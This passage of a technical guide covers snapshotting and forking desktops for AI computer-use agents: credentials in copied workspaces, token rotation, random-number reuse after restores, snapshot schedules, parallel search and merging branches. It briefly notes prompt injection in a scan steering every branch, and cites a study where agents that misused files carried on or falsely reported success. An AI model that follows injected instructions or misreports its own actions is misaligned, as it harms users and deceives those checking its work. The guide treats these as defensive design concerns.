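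Agents that need Windows programs can use Microsoft's cloud PC service, Windows 365 for Agents. Cloud PCs that persist for long-running work were only entering private preview in November, according to Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026). A persistent PC may still lack rollback, so an operator should ask whether the service can return a PC to a chosen moment with its programs still running.

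Before choosing a system, the operator should time its restores on typical tasks, with the usual programs open. The measurement should run from the restore request until the agent's program responds, because a machine can be running again well before the agent can use it.

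## Protecting credentials and logged-in sessions in a copied workspace

The more completely a system copies a desktop, the more of the user's logins the agent can use. If the user's browser is signed in to the company website when the desktop is copied, the copy is signed in too, and the agent can fetch the sales figures without a password. The copy also includes the user's other logged-in sessions, and the servers can't distinguish it from the original desktop.

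### What a copy contains

After a user logs in, a website gives the browser a session cookie, a string of characters that the browser sends back with every request. *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* (Helme, 2026) describes this cookie as a bearer token, meaning the website treats anyone who holds it as the user. The website checks the password and any second factor before it issues the cookie, so someone with a copy needs neither.

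A desktop usually holds several other kinds of credential.

| Credential | Where it is | What a copy allows |
|---|---|---|
| Session cookies | Browser profile and browser memory | Using every site where the user is signed in |
| App tokens | Settings files or program memory | Reading mail or cloud files through an app's access |
| Saved passwords | Browser or password manager | Logging in again after the session has ended |
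| SSH keys, used to log in to servers | A file, and often a helper program's memory | Changing remote servers and code |
| Unlocked keychain, the system's password store | Disk and memory | Reading the stored passwords, often without a further prompt |

Encrypting credentials on disk gives them only limited protection in a forked desktop. According to *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained* (Delitz, 2025), browsers on Windows encrypt cookies and passwords with a key tied to the user's login, but any program running as that user can use Windows to decrypt them. A fork copies both the encrypted data and the logged-in session, so programs in the fork can decrypt the data too. A password manager locked before the fork stays locked in the copy, so locking it first is a simple precaution.

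### Two browsers with one session

TClone closes a branch's connections to outside servers. When the branch reconnects, it sends the same cookie as the user's browser. Browsers open new connections all the time, so this looks to the website like one browser with two connections. Huang and colleagues write that closing the connections makes the clone explicit to the server, but this is true only of the connection, not the login.

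When a copied desktop includes the user's logged-in session, both desktops share whatever the website stores for that session. If the agent logs out in its branch, the website may log the user out as well. Discarding the branch doesn't restore the session, because the session was on the server. The website also records everything the agent did as the user's activity.

### How rotating tokens log everyone out

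Many apps use OAuth, a standard that lets an app access an account without the account's password. The app holds a short-lived access token and a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires.

Desktop apps generally can't keep a secret that proves their identity, so RFC 9700, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) security guidance for OAuth, requires servers to have a way to detect stolen refresh tokens that were issued to these apps. One permitted method is rotation, in which every renewal returns a new refresh token and invalidates the previous one.

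Rotation goes wrong when a system forks the desktop:

1. At 10:00 the system creates branches A and B. Both branches and the user's own desktop hold the same refresh token, R1.
2. At 10:12 the mail program in branch A renews its access. The server sends it a new refresh token, R2, and retires R1.
3. At 10:13 the mail program in branch B tries to renew with R1.
4. The server recognizes R1 as retired. Two parties have used the same token, which is what happens after a theft, and the server can't tell which of them is the real one. It revokes R2.
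5. No copy of the program can renew any more. As their access tokens expire, the user has to log in again, including on the original desktop.

Copies of a workspace inherit the same access token expiry time, so they try to renew the token at about the same moment and are likely to collide. If the token lasts an hour, a branch that runs for twenty minutes has a one-in-three chance of including a renewal.

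A rollback can cause the same failure with only one desktop. If the 10:00 snapshot contains R1 and the program renews at 10:12, a rollback at 10:20 restores R1, so the next renewal presents a retired token.

According to OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)*, a Codex login can stop renewing because another machine or job rotated the token first, or because someone restored an old login file. OpenAI tells developers to keep one login file per machine or per series of jobs that run one after another. But OpenAI's *Authentication* gives commands for copying that file into a container, which is compatible with the first guide only if the original and the copy don't both keep renewing. Codex renews only about every eight days, so about one in 576 twenty-minute branches would include a renewal, and a developer could run such branches for months before the first unexplained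 logout.

Some login services accept a refresh token again for a short time after it is first used. hhow09, in *oauth2 refresh token*, describes a grace period that Okta offers for apps that lose the server's reply on a poor connection and have to try again. This could keep two branches logged in if they renew within seconds of each other, but it probably wouldn't help a desktop rolled back by half an hour. A thief could also reuse a stolen token during the grace period.

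A better solution is to keep refresh tokens out of the branches. One program on the host can hold the refresh token, renew it, and give each branch only the current access token. But most desktop apps don't accept tokens this way. For those, the user can log in again inside the branch, which gives the branch its own session and refresh token. This takes a minute and may require a second factor, but the user can later end the branch's session without affecting their own.

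### Device-bound sessions

The other method in the IETF guidance is to tie a refresh token to a cryptographic key that only one client holds. Browsers are beginning to do something similar for cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials.

When the user logs in, the browser creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key in the computer's security chip, from which it can't be exported, and sends the public key to the website. The website then issues cookies that last only a few minutes. To get a new one, the browser has to use the private key to sign a challenge from the website. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) argues that hardware is necessary because no software on any operating system can reliably stop malware from copying cookies.

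Google made the feature publicly available in Chrome 146 for Windows in April 2026. In May, Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced that it was on by default for users of Google's office services on Windows. Helme's *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* reports that it has been rolling out gradually on Macs since Chrome 147. In October, Delitz also listed Microsoft's Edge 147 as supporting it, but found no support on Linux, no announced plans for Safari, and opposition from Firefox's maker, Mozilla.

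Each website must also add support, and few have. Report URI, a web-security service, has offered it at every login since 1 September, and three weeks later 67.7 percent of active sessions were using it. Helme cautions that most of Report URI's users are developers and security professionals, so other sites may see a lower share. Zorz (2026) reports in *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews* that Vercel, which hosts websites, was still introducing it slowly in November, partly because of special cases involving OAuth apps. If the browser lacks support, the session continues with an ordinary cookie.

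Whether a copied desktop stays logged in depends on where the copy runs. On a cloud computer, the copied cookie expires within minutes and the browser can't renew it without the original PC's key, so the agent has to log in again. A copy on the same PC can probably keep renewing the cookie. W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), doesn't discuss forks, but it says that any program running as the user will likely still be able to get signatures from the key. A virtual machine with a simulated security chip is less predictable, since copying the machine may copy the key too.

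Device binding would help if a hijacked agent uploaded the user's cookies to an attacker, because the attacker would have only minutes to use them. It wouldn't stop the agent from misusing the same session inside the branch. TClone and the other systems that fork Linux desktops can't use device binding for now, because browsers on Linux don't support it.

### What a rollback does to a login

A rollback restores the session cookie in the browser but doesn't change the session record on the server. If the website has since ended or replaced the session, the restored cookie no longer works and the user has to log in again. But some websites log a user out only by deleting the cookie from the browser, so rolling back to before the logout would log the user in again.

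One-time codes don't become unused again. Suppose the system took the snapshot while the browser was waiting for a code from a text message, and the user then entered it. After a rollback the browser asks for the code again, but the website rejects the old one. Authenticator apps that calculate codes from the time recover as soon as the clock is right. A saved list of recovery codes is more troublesome, because a rollback can remove the note of which ones the user has spent. (A rollback can also revive an approval that the agent has already used.)

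### Repeated random numbers

Restoring a snapshot that includes memory can also weaken encryption. Programs need unpredictable numbers to create keys, and they often prepare some of this randomness in advance. If the snapshot contains that randomness, every run from the snapshot may use the same numbers.

Ristenpart and Yilek (2010), in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, showed that restoring a snapshot could make real browsers reuse a secret. At the time, a browser usually set up a secure connection by sending the website an encrypted secret number, from which both sides derived the connection's keys. The researchers opened a browser in a virtual machine, took a snapshot, and visited one test server. They then restored the snapshot and visited a second server. Firefox sent both servers the same secret in all three trials, on Windows and on Ubuntu. Chrome did the same on Ubuntu if it had visited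 a secure site before the snapshot. The owner of the first server could therefore have decrypted recorded traffic between the user and the second.

Firefox added fresh randomness after every 100 mouse events, so it chose a new secret if the user moved the mouse about 100 pixels after the restore. An agent that jumps straight to a button might not produce enough events to trigger this. TLS 1.3, the current version of the web's encryption protocol, no longer sets up connections this way, so this attack applies to older software.

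The same researchers extracted the private key of a web server, which would let an attacker impersonate the site. The server used DSA, a signature method that needs a new random number k for every signature. One part of the signature is

s = (h + x·r) / k

where x is the private key, h is a fingerprint of the signed message, and r is a public number that depends on k. (The arithmetic is modulo a public prime number.) If a restored server signs two different messages with the same k, r is also the same, and subtracting one signature from the other gives

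s₁ − s₂ = (h₁ − h₂) / k

The attacker knows every value here except k, so they can calculate k and then x. Ristenpart and Yilek addressed this by mixing the random number with the message and the key before use, so a repeated random number still gives a different k for a different message.

*Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) reported cases in which Linux's own random number generator produced the same sequence each time a machine resumed from a given snapshot.

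The usual remedy now is a virtual device that signals when the machine has been restored to an earlier state or cloned. The device holds a 128-bit random identifier that changes in either case but stays the same through an ordinary pause or restart, according to UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID*. Linux has supported the device since version 5.18, as Firecracker's documentation notes, and uses each new identifier to reseed its random number generator.

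This refresh fixes the kernel's random number generator but not the generators inside individual programs, which remain identical after a clone (Chalios, *#snapsafe*, 2022). Linux developers later added a notice that programs can listen for. *#SNAPSAFETY* (2024), an AWS talk, calls the kernel mechanism "slightly racy", meaning that a program may request a random number just before the refresh. It is safest to reconnect a restored machine to the network only after the refresh is complete, and to restart any program that creates keys.

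A forked container has no such device, but the kernel's random number generator doesn't need one, because the host's kernel keeps running and is never rolled back. However, a browser copied with its memory may have its own generator, which would continue from the same point in every branch unless it takes fresh randomness from the kernel.

### Limiting what a branch can reach

Preventing an agent's branch from reading a key keeps the agent from leaking it. TClone's design gives each branch a security profile when it is forked. Huang and colleagues build the profiles by recording which system calls, files, devices and other resources each application uses while a person works in it. An agent may then use only those resources with that application. The agent has no part in creating the profile, so a hijacked agent can't grant itself more access.

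Two standard Linux features, seccomp and SELinux, enforce the list. Seccomp blocks system calls that are not on it, and SELinux does the same for files, devices and network sockets. This could remove most of a branch's access, since the OSWorld tasks described in the first section needed only about a quarter of the available system calls and a tiny fraction of the files.

Recordings of people miss some of what agents do. For example, a person renames scans in the file manager, but an agent may write a Python script or use xdotool, which generates clicks and keystrokes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this gap but say that a general restrictive profile still protects sensitive data in many application tasks. They say that installing software or changing system settings needs a separate policy because these tasks touch files all over the system.

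Access profiles based on files have two further weaknesses on a forked desktop. A browser keeps the cookies for all sites in one database, so an access profile that allows the browser to work also allows it to use every login. Blocking the file that holds an SSH key also doesn't remove the copy that a helper program loaded into memory before the fork. The system should end such programs in the branch before the agent starts, and ideally give the agent an empty browser profile in which the user logs in only to the site the task needs.

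### Four levels of access

The safest choice is the first one in this table that still lets the agent do the job.

| Access | How the agent gets the sales figures | What a hijacked agent could reach | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credentials | The user downloads them into the folder first | Only what is in the branch | The agent can't use any site that requires a login |
| A separate account | It logs in under its own read-only account | Whatever that account can see | Someone has to set up the account, and it lacks the user's own mail and files |
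| A narrow, short-lived token | It requests them through the site's interface for programs | The sales figures, until the token expires | The site must offer such tokens, and they rarely work for clicking through web pages |
| The user's own session | It uses the site as the user would | Everything the user can do there | Almost none, apart from unexpected logouts |

In the example, the user needs one set of figures and can download it in a minute, so the agent needs no credentials. If the report needs new figures every week, a read-only account is worth setting up. Where a site offers no narrower access, as with many personal accounts, it makes sense for the agent to use the user's own session, preferably through a fresh login inside the branch rather than a copied cookie.

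A token created for automation can still grant broad access. OpenAI's *Access tokens* warns that anyone who has a Codex access token can start runs as the person who created it. For most automated jobs, OpenAI recommends an API key, which is a fixed password for programs. Several branches can use the same key without logging each other out, but a stolen key works until someone revokes it.

### Secrets stored inside snapshots

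A snapshot that includes memory can contain passwords and keys that programs had decrypted for use, even if they are encrypted on the disk. Firecracker snapshots, for example, capture the memory of all running processes, according to AWS's *Working with snapshots*. Anyone who can read such a snapshot can search it for these secrets without starting the desktop.

Keeping snapshots on another machine protects them from the agent but also copies the secrets to that machine. The system should encrypt each snapshot before it leaves the user's computer and store the key outside the snapshot, where the agent can't access it. Full-disk encryption on the user's PC isn't enough, because it protects the disk only when the PC is off, and files copied to a server don't stay encrypted.

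*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) proposes an interface that lets programs mark memory for the system to wipe when it suspends the machine. A secret held in that memory never reaches the snapshot, but the program has to be able to get it again after a restore, which an ordinary word processor or browser can't be relied on to do.

Snapshots also preserve credentials the user thought they had removed. If the user deletes a saved password on Tuesday, Monday's snapshot still contains it. A home user could delete the memory snapshots after checking the agent's work and keep only file versions for longer, since the chance to recover an unsaved paragraph from last month rarely justifies storing passwords for that long.

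Deleting a snapshot may not erase its contents, because with copy-on-write, other snapshots may still use the same blocks. TClone's memory snapshots also rely on earlier ones for unchanged pages, so a password in Monday's snapshot has to stay on the disk as long as Tuesday's depends on it. Solid-state drives can retain old data for some time after deletion. Encrypting each independent chain of snapshots with its own key solves both problems, because destroying every copy of the key makes the whole chain unreadable.

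If someone may already have copied a snapshot, deleting it is not enough. The user has to invalidate the secrets in it by ending the sessions, revoking the tokens, replacing the SSH keys and changing the passwords. Device-bound cookies would stop working on another computer within minutes, but the saved passwords would work until they are changed.

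## Deciding how often to snapshot and how many branches to run

If the agent misfiles a scan at 10:19 and the last snapshot is from 10:00, a rollback discards nineteen minutes of its work. A snapshot every minute would limit the loss to about a minute, but each one takes time and disk space. Running ten branches is more likely to produce a good report than running one, but it costs about ten times as much, and someone or something has to pick the best report.

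### Four rules for when to save

The losses in this table assume that the user or the agent notices a mistake immediately.

| Rule | Work lost in a rollback | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every turn | One turn | Highest | Saves many nearly identical states |
| Before risky actions | None before the risky action, if the system recognized it | Low if few actions are risky | Risk is hard to recognize in advance |
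| Only when something has changed | One turn | Low if most turns only read | The system has to detect every change |
| At fixed intervals | Half an interval on average | Predictable | The last save may be long before the mistake |

Saving only before risky actions is difficult because a command often gives little sign of what it will do. In the Terminal-Bench runs that Wu and colleagues recorded for Crab, 60 percent of the agent's tool calls were shell commands. Only 5.3 percent of those commands contained the symbol that sends output to a file, and 1 percent explicitly started a background program. A command that runs a Python script looks the same whether the script prints a number or empties a folder. Mouse clicks are no easier to judge, since the harness receives only a pair of coordinates. A cautious system would have to treat most unfamiliar commands as risky, so it would save almost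 every turn.

Crab avoids this guesswork by checking after each turn what has changed. Overall, more than 75 percent of turns changed nothing that a later restore would need, though the share varied by agent.

| Agent and benchmark | No save needed | Files only | Files and programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Terminal-Bench | 87% | 5% | 8% |
| iFlow, Terminal-Bench | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| SWE-agent, SWE-bench | 75% | 25% | Almost none |

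These are command-line agents, and a desktop would probably have far fewer turns without changes. Crab counts any write to a running program's memory as a change, except in the agent's own program. An open browser writes to its memory all the time, even when the agent is only reading a page. A desktop system that followed Crab's rule strictly would therefore save almost every turn. To avoid this, it would need a way to ignore changes that don't matter, such as a new advertisement on a web page.

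### What saving every turn costs

Wu and colleagues found a median turn of 3.34 seconds in their Terminal-Bench runs and an expected 117 turns per task. At that pace a task takes about 391 seconds. Pausing one second per turn for a snapshot would add 117 seconds, or 30 percent. Skipping three quarters of the snapshots would reduce the added time to about 29 seconds, or 7.5 percent. The true percentages are probably lower, because some turns lasted more than a minute and the average turn must be longer than the median.

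Crab avoids most of this delay by saving while the model generates its reply. With Claude Code, the median wait for a reply was 3.1 seconds. Crab's file snapshots mostly took less than 0.1 seconds and its program snapshots took 0.7 to 1 second, so most finished before the reply arrived.

Saving becomes slow when many environments share a disk. Wu and colleagues ran up to 96 environments on one server with 128 processor cores, and caused one crash in each task except in the crash-free comparison. The table gives typical task times for Claude Code, in seconds.

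| Environments on the server | No crash and no snapshots | Crab | Everything saved every turn | Restart after the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 107 | 108 | 107 | 160 |
| 32 | 106 | 108 | 146 | 166 |
| 64 | 111 | 111 | 340 | 169 |
| 96 | 126 | 127 | 476 | 201 |

At 96 environments, saving everything made tasks take 3.78 times as long, which was much worse than never saving and restarting after the crash. Crab stayed within 1.9 percent of the crash-free time at every level with all three agents. But with 16 environments, saving everything was no slower than Crab.

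A home user with one or two branches is closer to the top row, so the 3.78 figure matters mainly to operators of large servers. The home user's problem is snapshot size. Programs on an office desktop can use several gigabytes of memory, and saving it may take longer than the model takes to reply.

SWE-agent hardly slowed down at any level, even when the system saved every turn, because its turns almost never changed anything except files. An agent that only tidies a folder can therefore take a file snapshot every turn with almost no slowdown.

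### Calculating a fixed interval

When snapshots do interrupt the work, the best interval depends on how long a save takes and how often the agent makes a mistake that needs a rollback. Suppose a save takes c seconds, the system saves every t seconds, and such a mistake happens once every m seconds on average. The saves take up a fraction c/t of the time. Each mistake loses half an interval on average, which adds t/(2m). The total is

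c/t + t/(2m)

and it is smallest when

t = √(2cm)

With a one-second save and one mistake an hour, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 3,600), or about 85 seconds. Saving and lost work together take up about 2.4 percent of the time. If a save takes 30 seconds, as it might for a large virtual machine, the best interval is almost eight minutes and the total is about 13 percent.

The formula also assumes that someone notices each mistake as soon as it happens. If the agent spoils the report in turn 4 and the user finds out in turn 20, a snapshot from turn 19 contains the mistake. The system therefore has to keep some older snapshots, including the one from before the agent started, however often it saves.

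A system can also take snapshots less often and replay the steps in between. BunshinRL, the training system built on BunshinFork, takes snapshots at selected points and records the agent's actions. To reach a point without a snapshot, it restores the nearest earlier one and repeats the actions from there, ideally while the model is working on its next reply. This is safe only for actions that have the same result each time and don't affect anything outside the workspace, such as searching within a document, which rules out submitting a form.

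For the folder and the report, a reasonable arrangement is one full snapshot before the agent starts, a file snapshot after every turn that changes a file, and a new full snapshot before the agent deletes anything or closes a program. File snapshots are used to recover single documents, and full snapshots to roll back the whole desktop.

### How much of a task goes into cloning

An agent that searches in parallel has to wait for its branches to run as well as for its snapshots. Huang and colleagues timed whole tasks on an ordinary desktop PC with TClone, CRIU, and KVM, the virtual-machine system built into Linux. They tested two pairings of agent and benchmark, including Agent S3 on OSWorld. Tasks finished up to 1.9 times as fast with TClone as with KVM, and up to 1.5 times as fast as with CRIU. The cloning step alone was up to 4.9 times as fast as with KVM and up to 3.4 times as fast as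 with CRIU.

These figures are enough to estimate how much of the task the slower systems spent on cloning. Let f be that share with KVM, and assume that everything else takes equally long with both systems. With TClone, the task then takes 1 − f + f/4.9 of its former time. A speedup of 1.9 means that this equals 1/1.9, so

f = (1 − 1/1.9) / (1 − 1/4.9) ≈ 0.60

The same calculation with 1.5 and 3.4 gives 0.47 for CRIU, so cloning would have taken about 60 percent of the task time with KVM and 47 percent with CRIU. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that the model accounted for less than half the time with either system.

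The estimate is rough because all four figures are maximums, and the task with the largest overall speedup may not be the one with the largest cloning speedup. Both speedups could be smaller on a typical task. Huang and colleagues found the biggest gains on short tasks, where cloning takes up more of the total time.

By the same arithmetic, cloning still takes between a fifth and a quarter of the task's time with TClone. That share will grow if models reply faster, unless cloning speeds up too.

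### How parallel search picks a result

In best-of-N, the simplest kind of parallel search, N copies of the agent each attempt the whole task and a judge picks one result. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Agent S3 on OSWorld. For each attempt, a model compares the screenshots from before and after every action and describes what changed. A second model then reads the descriptions of all the attempts together and chooses the best attempt.

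The next table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The single-attempt figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the benchmark's official results.

| Model | One attempt | Judge's pick of 4 | Judge's pick of 10 | At least one of 4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 49.8 | 57.0 | 60.2 | 68.2 |
| GPT-5 | 62.6 | 66.5 | 69.9 | 74.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.0 | 69.9 | Not reported | 74.5 |

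Five attempts each by GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 gave the best result, 72.6 percent, just above the 72.36 percent that people scored.

If attempts succeeded or failed independently, at least one of four attempts by GPT-5 would succeed 98 percent of the time. The actual figure is 74.7 percent because failures cluster on the same tasks. A model that can't use a spreadsheet feature will usually fail in every branch on a task that requires it.

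The judge also misses some successful attempts. With four GPT-5 attempts, a perfect judge would have raised the score by about 12 points over a single attempt, but the real one raised it by about 4. Part of that gap exists because the benchmark's scoring scripts reject some valid solutions. After checking the disputed cases by hand, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues put the judge's accuracy at 92.8 percent on tasks that had both a good and a bad attempt. In one of the remaining errors, the model describing an attempt missed the minus sign on a number. The same error in the sales report could turn a loss into a profit, so the user has reason to check the figures in the chosen branch.

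The judge's method matters as much as the number of attempts. When another judge scored ten GPT-5 Mini attempts one at a time instead of comparing them, the result was 50.4 percent, hardly better than a single attempt.

Each GPT-5 attempt cost 72 cents and took 15 minutes on average. Nine additional attempts on each of 100 tasks would cost $648 and solve about seven more tasks, or roughly $90 per additional task solved, excluding the cost of the judge. That might be worthwhile for a legal filing but probably not for a folder of scans. Prices have changed since 2025, but ten attempts still need about ten times as many model calls as one.

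### Branching in the middle of a task

Best-of-N repeats the early steps in every attempt, even when they go well. Tree search instead continues from promising intermediate states. Xu and colleagues report that in DAPLab's Waypoint test, tree search solved 20 percentage points more of a selected set of Terminal-Bench tasks than two fresh attempts did. The test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model.

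Tang, Chen and Lan (2026), in *Agent Alpha*, applied tree search to OSWorld. Their agent starts each round at the initial state and follows the most promising actions it has tried so far. When it reaches the end of a path, it tries up to five new actions and has a model score them side by side. It selects the action with the highest value of

Q + c√(N / (n + 1))

Here Q is the best score found so far on any path through that action, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries across all the actions available at that point. The constant c determines how strongly the search favours actions it has rarely tried.

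When Tang and colleagues used the average score for Q instead of the best, the success rate fell from 64 to 45 percent. Only one path needs to succeed, and averaging lowers its score by including the failures around it.

With GPT-5 Mini, Agent Alpha solved 64.3 percent of tasks, compared with 54.3 percent for Agent S3 with three attempts. But its successful tasks took 1,117 seconds on average, more than three times Agent S3's 313 seconds. More search didn't help much beyond five new actions per state and 20 rounds. With the stronger GPT-5.2, Agent Alpha reached 77.3 percent, but Tang and colleagues don't give a result for GPT-5.2 without search, so it isn't clear how much of that came from the search.

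The paper lists errors in rebuilding earlier states as one of three main causes of the remaining failures. Its method also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Even with a perfect desktop snapshot, that assumption can fail if a website changes between one branch's run and the next.

### Parallel search with newer models

Single attempts have since overtaken these search results, and a user could now get a better result from one attempt than from ten in 2025. When Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced *OSWorld*, the best model solved 12.24 percent of the tasks. In August 2026, according to Yutori, Claude Fable 5 solved 86.0 percent in a single attempt. A system called Intelligence-Indeed Agent achieved the highest verified score, 90.2 percent, also without multiple attempts. Steel.dev, another leaderboard, listed Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max at 86.1 percent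 in October.

The gain from search, measured in percentage points, seems to shrink as models improve. Ten attempts added 10.4 points for GPT-5 Mini and 7.3 for GPT-5. But as a share of the tasks each model failed on its own, the gains were almost the same, at 21 and 20 percent. If ten attempts also fixed about a fifth of Claude Fable 5's failures, it would gain less than three points. This estimate extrapolates from two older models, and the benchmark may score some of the remaining tasks wrongly.

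Harder tasks leave more room for improvement. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has longer tasks. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reports that the best score in late August was 73 percent, by an agent called Sai. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.57 percent. Models also go wrong partway through tasks like those in the original benchmark. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 intermediate goals, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7 percent on it, compared with 83.4 percent on OSWorld. Such goals could be natural points for an agent to take snapshots and start branches.

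Improving the agent itself can help more than adding branches. *StateAct* describes an agent that relies on programs' internal state before it looks at the screen. This design raised a fairly small model's score from 66.9 to 81.1 percent on the corrected version of OSWorld, and from 7.6 to 43.2 percent on OSWorld 2.0. No published test measures how much best-of-N search would add with these newer models.

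For most desktop tasks, it makes sense to start with one branch and try again only if the result is wrong. If a single attempt succeeds 86 percent of the time, one retry after each failure brings the average to 1.14 attempts per task, whereas two parallel branches always use two. Parallel branches are worth considering when the user is in a hurry, the task is hard, or failures are difficult to spot without another result to compare.

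### Branches that save time

A branch can also save time by running the agent's likely next action early. In a test by Wu and colleagues, a fast model guessed the next action and Crab ran it in a separate branch while the main model was still choosing. Crab kept the branch if the main model chose the same action and discarded it otherwise. When about half the guesses were right, the median coding task became 7.9 percent faster. The fast model was simulated, so a real one might do better or worse.

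BunshinRL uses the same idea for training, where an agent attempts the same tasks many times and learns from the results. It also saves the states that common sequences of actions lead to, so that later attempts can start from them. When Huang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, one round of OSWorld training took 17.0 minutes with both methods and 20.8 without them. The methods added only about 1 gigabyte to a peak of 69, and the model reached the same training scores with or without them.

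Sharing memory between the environments made a bigger difference. BunshinRL's peak memory was 30 percent lower than CRIU's on OSWorld and 43 percent lower than AgentENV's on WebArena, a set of website tasks. With CRIU, a full batch of WebArena environments didn't fit in the server's 256 gigabytes of memory.

### More branches, more external effects

Each branch is another chance for the agent to do something that no rollback can undo. If each branch has a chance p of sending an unwanted email, and the branches behave independently, the chance that at least one of N branches sends one is

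1 − (1 − p)^N

With a 1 percent chance per branch, this is 3.9 percent for four branches, 9.6 percent for ten and 14.9 percent for sixteen.

Branches aren't independent, because they run the same model on the same desktop. If one of the scans contains a prompt injection, all ten branches may follow it. The chance that at least one unwanted email goes out is therefore lower than the formula gives, but the chance that several go out together is higher. The expected number is Np in either case, which with ten branches is an average of one unwanted email per ten tasks.

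Running several branches can also repeat actions the user wants done only once. If the user asks the agent to email the finished report to a client, ten unrestricted branches could send ten versions, including the nine that the judge later rejects. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues warn that branches can also interfere with each other through shared email, cloud storage or shopping carts. For example, if two branches each put a train ticket in the user's online cart, either branch could buy both.

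Tree search can be riskier because it carries out actions just to see where they lead. With five new actions in each of 20 rounds, Agent Alpha could try 100 or more actions on a single task. These are harmless in a benchmark, but on a real desktop one of them could send a message.

A system that runs several branches should block their outgoing messages, purchases and form submissions during the search, or hold them as staged effects. If a task can't proceed without a real external action, such as a booking the website must confirm before the next step, it is better to run a single branch with the user's approval.

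## Committing chosen changes and releasing held-back actions

By 10:20 the agent has finished work in two branches of the user's 10:00 desktop. It has sorted the scans by date in one and by client in the other. In both, it has added the new sales figures to the report and, at the user's request, prepared an email sending the report to a client. Meanwhile, the user has rewritten the report's introduction on the original desktop. The user now wants to keep one of the sorted folders, the new figures and their own introduction, and to send the email only once.

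Getting there takes eight steps:

1. Choose a branch and freeze it, so that nothing changes during the review.
2. List every file the agent created, changed, moved or deleted there.
3. Compare the list with the user's own changes since the fork.
4. Resolve any conflicts.
5. Review changes to sensitive places, such as startup settings and login files.
6. Take a snapshot of the user's desktop, then apply the approved changes to it.
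7. Release the email.
8. Discard the other branch, including its email.

The list in step 2 has to come from the filesystem, because an agent's own summary is unreliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the harmful cases where the agent's reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 percent and gave a false account in 11 percent. One agent erased a file and immediately reported that there had been no problems.

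### Promoting a branch or merging its files

The simplest commit is promotion, in which the whole branch replaces the user's workspace. Files, program memory and windows all come from the same desktop, so they match. Promotion works well if nobody has touched the original since the fork, for example after an overnight job.

If the user has kept working, the changes have to be merged instead, which requires three versions of each file: the one from 10:00, the agent's and the user's. If only one side has changed a file, the merge takes that side's version. If both have changed it differently, there is a conflict. The 10:00 version is needed to tell which side made a change. For example, if the user saved a new scan at 10:12, it would be missing from the agent's branch, and without the 10:00 version the system couldn't tell whether the user had added it or the agent had deleted it.

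*StagedWorkspace* (2026) describes a workspace for agents that handle office documents. The workspace detects conflicts using a fingerprint of each file's contents. Every proposed change carries the fingerprint of the version the agent started from. If the user's current file has a different fingerprint, the change is stale, and the agent or a reviewer has to reconcile the two versions. Other changes can go ahead.

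Merge tools can combine two versions of a plain text file line by line. A word-processor document is usually a compressed package, so an ordinary merge tool can detect only that the two versions differ, and the user has to combine them with the word processor's comparison feature. Even a merge without conflicts can produce a wrong document. For example, if the user adds an introduction that mentions last quarter's total and the agent updates the sales table, the edits don't overlap, but the introduction and the table disagree.

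Program memory can't be merged. Software can match up the parts of two versions of a file because a file has a name and usually a known format. A program's memory is full of values that refer to one another by numerical address, and the two copies of the program have used those addresses independently since the fork. The address that holds the user's new paragraph in one copy may hold part of the sales table in the other. Merged memory would contain references to the wrong data, so the program would probably crash or damage the document.

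Huang and colleagues report that when TClone commits a running program, it replaces the program's entire memory with the branch's version. Doing this to the word processor would bring in the agent's document and lose anything the user hadn't saved. The user should instead save and close the report, merge the files, and open the result.

Saving the report just before the fork also helps. Otherwise the unsaved paragraph is missing from the 10:00 file but present in both copies of the word processor. Both copies later save it, so the merge finds two additions in the same place.

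*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) recommends merging when several agents build one thing together, and picking a single winner when they try rival solutions. The example needs both methods. The two sorted folders are rival solutions, so the user picks one, but the user's and the agent's contributions to the report have to be merged.

### BranchFS and the frozen origin

BranchFS, a Linux filesystem from February 2026, avoids conflicts by not merging branches. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes the filesystem's central rule, the frozen origin, which makes the original files read-only while branches exist. Each branch stores its changed files in its own layer, along with markers for deleted files. When the first branch commits, BranchFS applies that branch's deletions to the original, copies in its changed files, and invalidates all sibling branches.

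A branch can also have its own branches, and each commits only to the level above. An agent could sort the scans by client in one branch, try two naming schemes in branches of that branch, and keep the better one without touching the original.

Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000, because BranchFS only creates an empty layer. Committing takes longer when more data has changed.

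| Changed data | Time to commit | Time to discard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 KB | 0.3 ms | 0.3 ms |
| 100 KB | 0.5 ms | 0.4 ms |
| 1 MB | 2.1 ms | 0.9 ms |

Like OverlayFS, BranchFS copies whole files, so committing a small edit to a 300-megabyte scan would take roughly half a second at the rate in the table.

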